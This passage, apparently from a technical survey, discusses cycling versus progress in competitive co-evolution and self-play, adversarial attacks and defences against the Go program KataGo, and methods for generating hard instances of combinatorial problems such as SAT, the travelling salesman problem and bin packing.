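The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents. The *hall of fame*, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997, stores the best individual from each generation and supplies some of a learner's opponents. Losing to an old strategy therefore lowers the learner's score.

The hall of fame keeps growing, however. If it holds 1,000 opponents and a learner meets ten of them at random, the learner has only a 1 per cent chance of meeting a particular opponent that exposes a flaw. Many of the other games are against early players that are too weak to teach it much. The hall of fame also rewards historical progress directly, but it rewards global progress only if the skills generalise. In at least one earlier experiment, individuals that evolved with a hall of fame lost to those that evolved without one.

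Another approach keeps only informative opponents, which some learners beat and others don't. Edwin de Jong's MaxSolve algorithm of 2005 limits the size of its collection by removing opponents that are redundant or worse than others in every respect. This avoids games against useless opponents, but the program has to record many results to decide which to remove. A rule that removes apparently weaker opponents can also discard a useful one in a game with cycles, where a generally weak player may be the only one that exposes a particular flaw.

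*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares four methods on simulated wheeled robots in a small arena, where predators try to touch prey as quickly as possible and prey try to stay free. Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The champions of all the runs then played each other. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both predators and prey:

| Method | Predators | Prey |
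|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive of up to 25,000 selected opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Hall of fame shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| No archive, but a check against unfamiliar opponents | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The second method adapted MaxSolve to games with cycles, and its advantage over the plain hall of fame wasn't statistically significant. The last method trains robots against ten opponents for 20 generations, then tests them against all 80 in the current population. A changed robot replaces an existing one only if it does better than that robot in this wider test. The extra games this requires counted towards the 75 billion steps.

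All four methods made global progress over the long run, which weakens the earlier claim that cycling is the usual result. But only the last method improved in every phase, and the others sometimes got worse. Even the last method's champions had weaknesses, such as a generally good predator that spun harmlessly in place whenever a certain prey moved back and forth. The experiment covers only one task, with small networks, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other tasks or larger networks.

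### Separating skill from cycles

A game can contain both cycles and real differences in skill. In *transitive* games, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so training against the latest champion can't go in circles. David Balduzzi and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes the same split for any table of results between pairs of players.

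Suppose three players have the following results, where each entry is the row player's probability of winning minus one half:

| | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) sets out the calculation. The transitive part of a pairing is the difference between the two players' means, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

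| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C against A | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C, so these results contain no cycle. The cyclic part only makes A's win over C narrower than their skills would suggest. If the gaps in skill shrink from 0.2 to 0.05 while the cyclic part stays the same, A still beats B and B still beats C, each by 0.25, but C now beats A by 0.1. A run can therefore begin with clear progress and start cycling when the players become more equal. The split between skill and the cyclic part also depends on which players are in the table, since adding players changes the means.

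Cycles make individual players hard to rank, so Balduzzi and colleagues scored whole populations. One population's score against another is the value of a game in which each side chooses its best mix of members. In rock-paper-scissors, a population with only rock and paper scores −1/3 against one with all three. Adding scissors raises its score to 0, although scissors is no better than rock or paper on its own. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* therefore treats learning as growing a population rather than searching for the best single player. This supports the equilibrium view, but the developer has to keep the whole population and play a mix of its members.

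### Spinning tops

Cycling may hinder progress more at some skill levels than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that many games have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that skill. Very weak players lose in much the same way, and there are few ways to play almost perfectly. At intermediate skill levels, many styles can beat one another in cycles.

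Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a wide class of games has this shape and found it in nine games they examined. They identified the shape with *Nash clustering*, which finds an equilibrium mix of the available strategies, sets aside the strategies in that mix as the top layer, and repeats on the rest. A layer with many strategies suggests many cycles at that level.

Records of human play fit the pattern too. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) groups players by Elo, a standard strength rating, and finds the spinning-top shape whether it measures a layer's skill by ratings or by win rates. *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same shape in games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform. These are weaker tests of the hypothesis than they may seem. In the chess data, a "strategy" is the average of everyone in a rating band, which can hide cycles between individual styles.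 Chance errors in the win rates between neighbouring bands can also create false cycles.

Suppose 50 strategies at the same level each have a counter among the others. A learner that trains against only one of them can win by switching to its counter without becoming more skilful, but a learner that has to beat all 50 must find a better strategy. The hypothesis therefore implies that the population needs to be largest in the middle of the top and can be smaller near the tip. Czarnecki and colleagues report that population size affected whether learning converged in their games.

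This may be partly why AlphaStar benefited so much from human recordings, which let its learners start above the lowest levels. It would also help explain how plain self-play has succeeded in some large games. But a narrow tip can still contain cycles, and the number of cycles doesn't determine how badly a strong player loses to the one strategy that beats it.

### Learning rules that orbit an equilibrium

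Cycling can also come from the learning rule. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in 2018 that a large family of common rules doesn't settle in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability. When the updates are infinitely small, players starting from almost any point return close to it infinitely many times. The family includes methods that gradually shift probability towards actions that have done well, such as the weighting method in Shah's proof of the minimax theorem.

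Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Let r, p and s be a learner's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors against a copy of itself. Under one of these rules, each probability grows at a percentage rate equal to that action's average payoff:

- rock grows at the rate s − p;
- paper grows at the rate r − s;
- scissors grows at the rate p − r.

The three rates always add up to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. The product is 1/27, or about 0.037, at the equilibrium, but 0.024 for a learner that starts at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. That learner therefore circles the equilibrium forever, although its average play approaches one third of each action.

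With fixed-size updates, the learner gets further away. A single update with a step size of 1 takes it to about 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13, and the product falls to 0.022.

The theorem shows that small, careful updates are not enough by themselves to prevent cycling. It doesn't cover methods that play the average policy instead of the latest one, as in fictitious play, or that add a penalty pulling the policy inwards, as Sokota and colleagues did for Stratego.

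### Digital Red Queen

Biologists use the Red Queen, a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in place, as an image for species that must keep adapting to one another. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs that must do the same improve or only keep pace with one another. It used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called *warriors* share a computer's memory. A warrior can overwrite any instruction there, including its opponents' and its own, and the goal is to keep running while making the others crash.

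A run starts with one warrior. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies warriors. Each new warrior fights all the earlier champions in a single battle, and the one that does best becomes the next champion. The surviving warriors share the points available at each moment, so a warrior scores more by lasting longer and by eliminating others. In a two-player battle, a warrior that makes its opponent crash halfway through scores 1.5 to the opponent's 0.5.

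Within a round, the program keeps the best warrior of each of many types, defined by how much memory a warrior uses and how many parallel processes it starts. This prevents a single design from taking over the search. When Kumar and colleagues removed this feature, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

The first experiment used a separate search against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people. As a group, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of these opponents. But individually they beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average, so most had specialised in their training opponent.

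The main experiment consisted of 96 runs, each starting from a different human warrior. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors and measured the share each beat or tied with. On average, this share rose over the rounds. One champion, chosen as an example, beat 80 per cent of the human warriors and tied with another 4 per cent. Apart from any used as starting points, these opponents played no part in choosing the champions, so the rise is evidence that the champions improved against opponents outside their training history.

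The champions of different runs also became more alike in how they scored against the human warriors, although their code did not. Within each run, this pattern of scores changed less and less. Part of that slowdown follows from the design, because each new champion is a smaller share of a growing group of opponents, but this doesn't explain why separate runs became more similar. The convergence between runs was weak. It showed up only in statistics over many runs, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

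The researchers measured cycling by counting sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The total number of these cycles fell by 77 per cent, though not to zero, when warriors trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest. The share of human warriors that champions could beat or tie with rose even in the runs that trained only against the latest champion. Cycling and progress can therefore happen in the same run, as one would expect in a game that has both a transitive and a cyclic part.

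The human warriors were a fixed set and didn't adapt to the champions. The experiment is good evidence that a history of opponents produces more general play in Core War, but it doesn't measure how easy it would be to write a new warrior that beats a particular champion.

### How to tell progress from cycling in a given game

A developer could settle the question for a particular game and training method as follows:

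1. Run the training many times from different starting points, and save copies of the learner at regular intervals.
2. Set some of the runs aside, and use their strongest players as a fixed group of opponents for the saved copies from the other runs.
3. For each saved copy, train a new opponent to beat it, with the same attacker budget every time, and record how much that opponent wins.

If the method makes lasting progress, later copies should do better against the fixed group, and the new opponents should gain less from them. If it only cycles, each copy may beat the one before, but neither measure will improve over the run. A learner could also do better against the fixed group while the new opponents gain as much as before, which would mean that it was getting better at ordinary play but was still just as easy to attack. Where the method's guarantee applies to an average or a mix of policies,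 the developer should test that average or mix rather than the latest policy.

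## Whether robustness survives a newly trained attacker: the Go experiments

Researchers have repeatedly trained new opponents to beat frozen copies of a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

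*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues that robustness should be unusually easy to achieve in Go. The best programs are much stronger than people, so a lack of general ability can't explain a defeat. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter every pixel. The game is zero-sum, so self-play already rewards each side for punishing the other's mistakes, and a program doesn't have to give up any ordinary skill to resist attack. If robustness fails in Go, there is less reason to expect it in messier domains.

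The experiments use KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that learns by self-play and searches before each move much as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, each of which typically adds one position to the tree of continuations. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move for the December 2023 KataGo network they tested.

An *adversarial policy* is a strategy that follows the rules of the game but aims to make a particular opponent play badly. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated such policies in 2020 against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. Those robots were less capable than people, so they might have lost simply because they weren't good enough.

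### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a new player against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. It first played early versions of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and more search as its win rate rose.

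The first attack took 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

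They trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that has been much harder to fix. The attacker leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker slowly encloses from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring. In one game analysed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the encirclement begins at move 74 and takes more than 100 moves. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

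This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues, who used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation, put the figure at 10 per cent.

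The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts fewer cycles among stronger players. The hypothesis may still hold for players who are strong in general, but it doesn't rule out a strong player losing to a weak one with one effective trick.

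A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it for analysis, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

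Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These figures are low, but the attacker had learned to predict KataGo's moves, not theirs. People have used the cyclic attack to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

### Training on hand-made positions

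In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions based on the cyclic attack. He later added more positions, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker.

But this protection failed against an attacker that trained again. Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised the attacker's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computation that went into the defended network. The retrained attacker still used a cyclic attack, slightly changed. The summary figure is given without the amount of search KataGo used, which makes a large difference. Against the network from December 2023, an adapted cyclic attacker won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

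Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 network by starting from an early version of the original attacker, before it had discovered the cyclic attack. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more. The mistake is especially odd because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

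Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's from 65 to 3 per cent. The researchers then trained another cyclic attacker for 293 GPU-days, starting from one that Wang and colleagues had trained the year before. The new attacker beat the May 2024 network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

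### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training a defender and training an attacker, starting with the KataGo network from June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. Each round went as follows:

1. The defender trained until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped rising. It played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
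2. The researchers froze the new defender.
3. The attacker trained against it until the attacker won most games at a chosen level of search, or until the researchers ended the round because of its cost or slow progress.

They then played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. The attackers also generally did better against older defenders than newer ones. Both sides therefore improved over time rather than cycling.

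The defenders' training data still included games from every earlier round, which gave them some help in remembering old attacks. The attackers' training data from each round dropped out during the next round, so their success against older defenders probably came from strategies that worked against all of them.

The ninth defender was still easy to beat. The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The attacker had used 26 per cent as much computation as the defender.

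The researchers also trained a new attacker, starting from the early version that had led to the gift attack. Like an outsider who can download only the finished program, it had no access to the first eight defenders. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, and it too had learned a cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to link parts of the ring with *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. This shape is normally secure, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other. The attacker leaves many of its own stones open to capture, then threatens to split a joint. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the exposed stones, but it reconnects the joint instead, which fills the ring's last empty point and loses the whole ring.

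All nine attackers also used cyclic groups, but they varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see these as small variations on one idea, and anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others. The defenders learned to stop individual versions without learning the general principle.

The extra training also made the defender weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the ninth defender lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended network it had started from. This training procedure didn't achieve both robustness and strength, though Tseng and colleagues may be right that the two don't fundamentally conflict in Go.

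### A vision transformer

Most of the programs known to have the cyclic weakness use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A *vision transformer* can combine information from distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this problem.

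Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, an adapted version of the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

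The weakness can therefore appear without a convolutional network. However, KataGo's June 2022 network took more than 21,000 GPU-days to train, so this experiment doesn't show how a much larger, stronger transformer would do. Tseng and colleagues also cite a part-convolution, part-transformer design that handled a set of cyclic positions better than an ordinary network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

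### What the defences gained

The defences made some attacks much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. The compute column below gives the attacker's training computation as a share of the network's, and the others give the attacker's win rate at each number of visits:

| Network | Attacker | Compute | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
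| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Adapted cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from early version | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from original cyclic attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
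| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

After nine rounds, neither fresh attacker won more than 5 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97 per cent against the undefended network. This is a gain for anyone who runs KataGo with that much search. But the ninth attacker won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against searches of up to 512, so there are effective attacks at high search that the fresh attackers hadn't found. Their progress had levelled off, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

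More search helps, but it makes up for this weakness more slowly than for ordinary ones. Tseng and colleagues compared each attacker with a copy of the defended program whose search stayed fixed. The program needed a larger increase in search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome its copy.

The compute percentages are based on a total that includes teaching the network to play Go. The defended network from the nine rounds took 28,296 GPU-days to train, of which 21,681 came before any defence. The defence itself took about 6,600, including training the attackers it faced. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5 per cent of the total but about 21 per cent of the compute used for defence. The attacker still needed much less compute than the defence, but the 5 per cent figure overstates the difference.

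The 26 per cent for the ninth attacker includes the compute used to train all the attackers before it, which is also included in the defence's total. Its last round took 1,005 GPU-days. For the transformer, the 467 per cent is mostly the compute used to train the original attacker, and adapting that attacker took fewer GPU-days than training the transformer.

Stopping an attack takes relatively little compute once someone has found it. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defender learned to beat the latest attacker in 8 GPU-days, and the next attacker trained for 1,195. But making a defender safe in advance requires the compute to find many such attacks.

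### Why the weakness persists

Self-play may have caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong copy that judges positions the same way discourages exploration. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. The weakness appears in separately developed programs and in both kinds of network, and self-play is one of the main things they share. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't train a comparable program by another method, and they can't rule out a more general limitation of deep learning.

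In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains the failure in more detail. An *eye* is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players often treat an eye as false if the opponent holds at least two of the four corner points around it. This rule of thumb usually works, but in a group that loops back on itself, two apparently false eyes can work as real ones. Such groups are rare in self-play games, so the network applies patterns from ordinary groups to them and gets them wrong. People sometimes make the same mistake at first, but a few examples usually correct it.

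But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the nine rounds supplied many cyclic groups and the defender still failed on new ones. Wu thinks there are too many combinations to cover by adding positions, since groups can differ in size, the number and kind of their eyes, and how many other groups are fighting them. On this account, self-play left the gap, which is hard to close because the defender generalises poorly.

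Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation, since regaining a high win rate against a defended network took more computation than attacking an undefended one. In later experiments, the computation needed for an attack did not rise steadily. Adapting the cyclic attacker took 1,155 GPU-days against the May 2023 network, 1,098 against the December 2023 network and 293 against the May 2024 network, and the win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 65 to 75 per cent. Tseng and colleagues think the 1,098-GPU-day run was slow because it used a long sequence of practice opponents and happened to find an attack that was hard to improve, so they don't conclude that the May 2024 network was easier to exploit.

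Such luck makes all the estimates of how much training an attack needs uncertain. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against its own defender, which could have looked like a successful defence. The ninth attacker then beat all three of those defenders, even with high search settings. The amount of training used in a successful attack is therefore only an upper limit on the amount needed to beat a network.

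### Since 2024

KataGo has since moved to transformer models. Its training log lists the first official release with them in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in August. The developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. However, the log's strength ratings come from games among KataGo networks, so they provide little evidence of how the new models would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat them.

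There is no known published test of a newly trained attacker against a KataGo network or comparable Go program from 2025 or 2026. Wu says in the interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that "the issue is still unsolved" as a research problem. That is a developer's judgement, and it doesn't measure how much compute a new attack would take.

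Several defences also remain untested at this scale. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population, as PSRO does, or steering self-play towards equilibrium, as DeepNash does. Either might find cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness. Another option is to keep updating the program while attackers learn to beat it, since all these attacks relied on a frozen target. Tseng and colleagues also recommend developing more efficient ways to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them.

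Those attacks would have to be varied, since all nine rounds produced versions of the same idea. Samvelyan used a search designed for variety on TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and keeps the situation with the highest estimated regret for each combination of area and comparison player, much as Kumar and colleagues kept the best warrior of each type. Go has no equally obvious way to sort attacks into types, and the defender would still have to generalise from the attacks the search found.

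### What a successful defence would have to show

A convincing test would train several new attackers against the finished program. Some should start from known attacks and others from early or random starting points, because the starting point affected which weakness an attacker found. At least one run should continue well past the point where progress seems to stop. The results should cover a wide range of search levels, since an attacker that wins 81 per cent of games at 512 visits can win only 4 per cent at 4,096.

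The program should also keep its ordinary strength, and it should not lose through blunders that an amateur could easily prevent. Tseng and colleagues call this second property *human robustness*, and none of their defended networks had it.

No defence can make the compute needed for an attack unlimited, because an attacker who repeats the program's entire training would end up with an equally strong player and win about half the games. A defence would therefore succeed if even the most efficient attack anyone can find took nearly as much compute as training a rival program. Against KataGo's defended networks, attacks that won more than half their games took between 5 and 26 per cent of that compute.

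## How hard combinatorial instances are generated, and for whom they are hard

A Go program's weakness shows only when an opponent exploits it, because nobody can calculate perfect play. Combinatorial problems, which ask for the best choice from a finite but enormous set, are easier to study in this respect. For small instances an exact solver can find the best answer, so a generator can measure how badly another program did. Four of these problems come up repeatedly:

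- *Satisfiability* (SAT) asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause of a formula true.
- The *travelling salesman problem* asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once.
- *Bin packing* asks how to fit items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible.
- *Mixed-integer programming* asks for the cheapest values of a set of variables under linear constraints, when some of the variables must be whole numbers.

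All four are NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of them quickly.

### Three measures of hardness

An instance can be hard in three senses. A solver may take a long time to find the best answer and prove it optimal. An algorithm's answer, or its estimate of the best answer, may be far from the optimum. Or one particular solver may fail, for example by running out of time on an instance that other solvers finish.

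An instance can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) describes a 20-city travelling salesman instance on which Concorde, the standard exact solver, needed about eight seconds. A simple method that keeps swapping pairs of roads came within 1 per cent of the optimum from 262 of 300 starting points. The instance is very hard for its size when measured by running time, but a good tour is easy to find. Concorde probably spent most of its time proving that no better tour exists.

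Running time depends on the solver as well as the instance. Fravel and colleagues therefore also use a portfolio measure, min_i time(S_i, I), the time that the fastest of several solvers S_i takes on instance I. A formula that is hard for one solver but easy for another gets a low score.

### Random formulas near the threshold

The simplest way to get hard SAT instances involves no learning. In 3-SAT each clause names three variables or their negations, such as "x or not y or z". A random assignment of true and false breaks a given clause one time in eight. With n variables and m random clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is therefore

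2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

which falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable. In practice most large random formulas stop having solutions at a ratio of about 4.27. The average stays high for longer because a few formulas have a great many solutions.

Random formulas tend to be hardest near a ratio of 4.27 clauses per variable. At much lower ratios, they have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, and at much higher ratios, the solver reaches contradictions early in its search. In tests by Fravel and colleagues, the fastest of three solvers took about 0.01 seconds on a typical random formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, and 0.94 seconds on one with 854 clauses, a ratio of 4.27.

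Random instances of other problems can be misleading. The computer scientist David Johnson warned that some common kinds of random travelling salesman instance get easier as they grow, so a solver that does well on them may not do well on other kinds.

### Evolving instances against a solver

In 2006 Jano van Hemert published a method that evolves instances by using a solver's effort as the fitness score, much as Hillis scored his parasites by the errors they exposed. For the travelling salesman problem, an instance was a list of city positions. Mutation moved some of the cities, and the instances that required the most effort from the solver produced the next generation. He also applied the method to satisfiability and constraint satisfaction, and got instances harder than those in popular benchmarks.

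Kate Smith-Miles and her colleagues evolved some instances to be hard and others to be easy, to learn which features of an instance make it hard for which algorithm. Smith-Miles and Simon Bowly later evolved instances towards combinations of features that existing benchmarks lacked.

*Hard Instances on Demand* turns van Hemert's idea into a routine that anyone with a solver can run:

1. Write each instance as a list of numbers. For 20 cities, this is the 190 distances between pairs.
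2. Choose a size at which a random instance takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to solve.
3. Run 20 general-purpose search methods, several of them evolutionary, for 15,000 trials each. They see only the solver's running time.
4. Give the best two or three types of method 100,000 trials in each of five runs.
5. Measure the hardest instances again on a single quiet machine, using random seeds that played no part in the search.

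The last step matters because Concorde makes random choices, and a search can find instances that are slow only for the seeds it tried. One travelling salesman instance dropped from 9.97 seconds to 1.31 when the seeds changed. The table gives the main results as median times in seconds:

| Problem | Hardest random draw | Found by search | Same instance, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 200 variables | 0.47 | 12.0 | – |
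| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | 0.79 | 13.5 | 7.99 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 points | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs on 5 machines | 4.5 | 238.6 | 235.3 |

The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and the flow shop problem is to find the fastest schedule for jobs that each pass through the same machines. Random sampling got at least as many trials as one run of the search but less computing time, because the search tested harder instances, which take longer. The difference in computing time can hardly explain the search's 53-fold gain on the flow shop problem, where the random sample was twice as large as a search run. On Hamiltonian cycles, the search gained less than a factor of two once the seeds changed.

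The search was given no description of a hard instance, yet it produced some known patterns. When the number of clauses could vary, the search settled on 4.4 per variable, just above the threshold. The hard networks were only two or three links short of having a Hamiltonian cycle. The hard schedules had one job nearly twice as long as the average and one machine with about half the average load. The hard travelling salesman instances shared no single pattern. One had nearly equal distances throughout, while an even harder one had widely varying distances.

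Experts can still make harder instances by hand. The weaker of the two best SAT formulas was harder than 78 per cent of the 498 competition formulas that were no larger. But the rest, which were at least as hard, all came from seven families that people had designed around hidden contradictions. Concorde also failed to solve most of a hand-made set of travelling salesman instances within the 60-second limit.

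### Programs that print bad cases

*The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches for short programs that print instances, because people can rarely tell from a bare list of, say, 190 distances why an instance is hard or how to make a bigger one. The search uses FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs. The model receives an earlier program and a request to improve it, but not the code that scores the results. The system runs the new program, scores the instance it prints and stores both for later rounds. People then read the best programs, remove what isn't needed, and try to prove something about what remains.

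The bin-packing case concerns Best-Fit, a rule that puts each arriving item into the fullest bin with room for it. An adversary picks the item sizes, but the items arrive in random order. The score is the average number of bins Best-Fit uses, divided by the smallest possible number. The worst previously known instance had a ratio of 1.3, and a proof rules out anything above 1.7.

The search started with three items of sizes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and bins of size 1. One of the programs it found begins with items of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which fill two bins exactly. It then splits the 0.8 into seven items of 0.114 and the 0.4 into five of 0.08. When the items arrive in random order, the pieces get mixed up and Best-Fit nearly always needs a third bin, so the ratio of bins used to the optimal two was 1.497.

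The researchers saw that they could simplify this by dividing each bin into equal pieces. Scaled to whole numbers, the bins have capacity m(m + 1), and there are m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m. The large items exactly fill one bin and the small items exactly fill another. No mixture of the two sizes fills a bin exactly, so any packing that mixes them in a bin needs a third bin.

Take m = 6, which gives bins of 42, six items of size 7 and seven of size 6. The first six items all go into the first bin, whatever they are. If they include both sizes, they come to between 37 and 41, and nothing else fits. Best-Fit therefore succeeds only if the first six items are all the same size, which happens in 8 of the 1,716 possible orders. In general the ratio is

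3/2 − (m + 2) / (2 × C(2m + 1, m))

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose which m places in the order hold the large items.

| m | Bin capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.4286 |
| 6 | 42 | 1.4977 |
| 10 | 110 | 1.49998 |

People's refinements barely raised the ratio above 1.497, but they turned a list of decimals into a family of instances with a proof that the ratio approaches 1.5. The smallest case in the family equals the old record. An ordinary local search on the item sizes had reached 1.478, but it produced an irregular list of 13 numbers with no pattern that people could extend.

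Nikoleit and colleagues applied the same approach to three other problems:

| Quantity | Earlier record | Program search | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit's bins against the optimum | 1.3 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Cost of requiring clusters to nest inside one another | 1 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| A rounding method for placing fuel around a circuit, against the optimum | 2 | 3.05 | 4.65 |
| Longest intermediate list in a knapsack algorithm against its final list | 2 | 647 | No fixed limit |

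The last result settled an open question by showing that the knapsack algorithm can take vastly more time than the size of its input and output would account for. The fuel result disproved a conjecture that the ratio never exceeds 2.

The method failed on several other problems. For two clustering questions, it either could not match the known bounds or improved them only slightly, in a way that didn't generalise. It also found no readable improvement for Best-Fit on large bin-packing instances. The family above doesn't help there because its optimum is always two bins. Best-Fit uses one extra bin, a 50% excess that would be negligible if the optimum were a thousand bins.

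### Rewarding a model for the solver's effort

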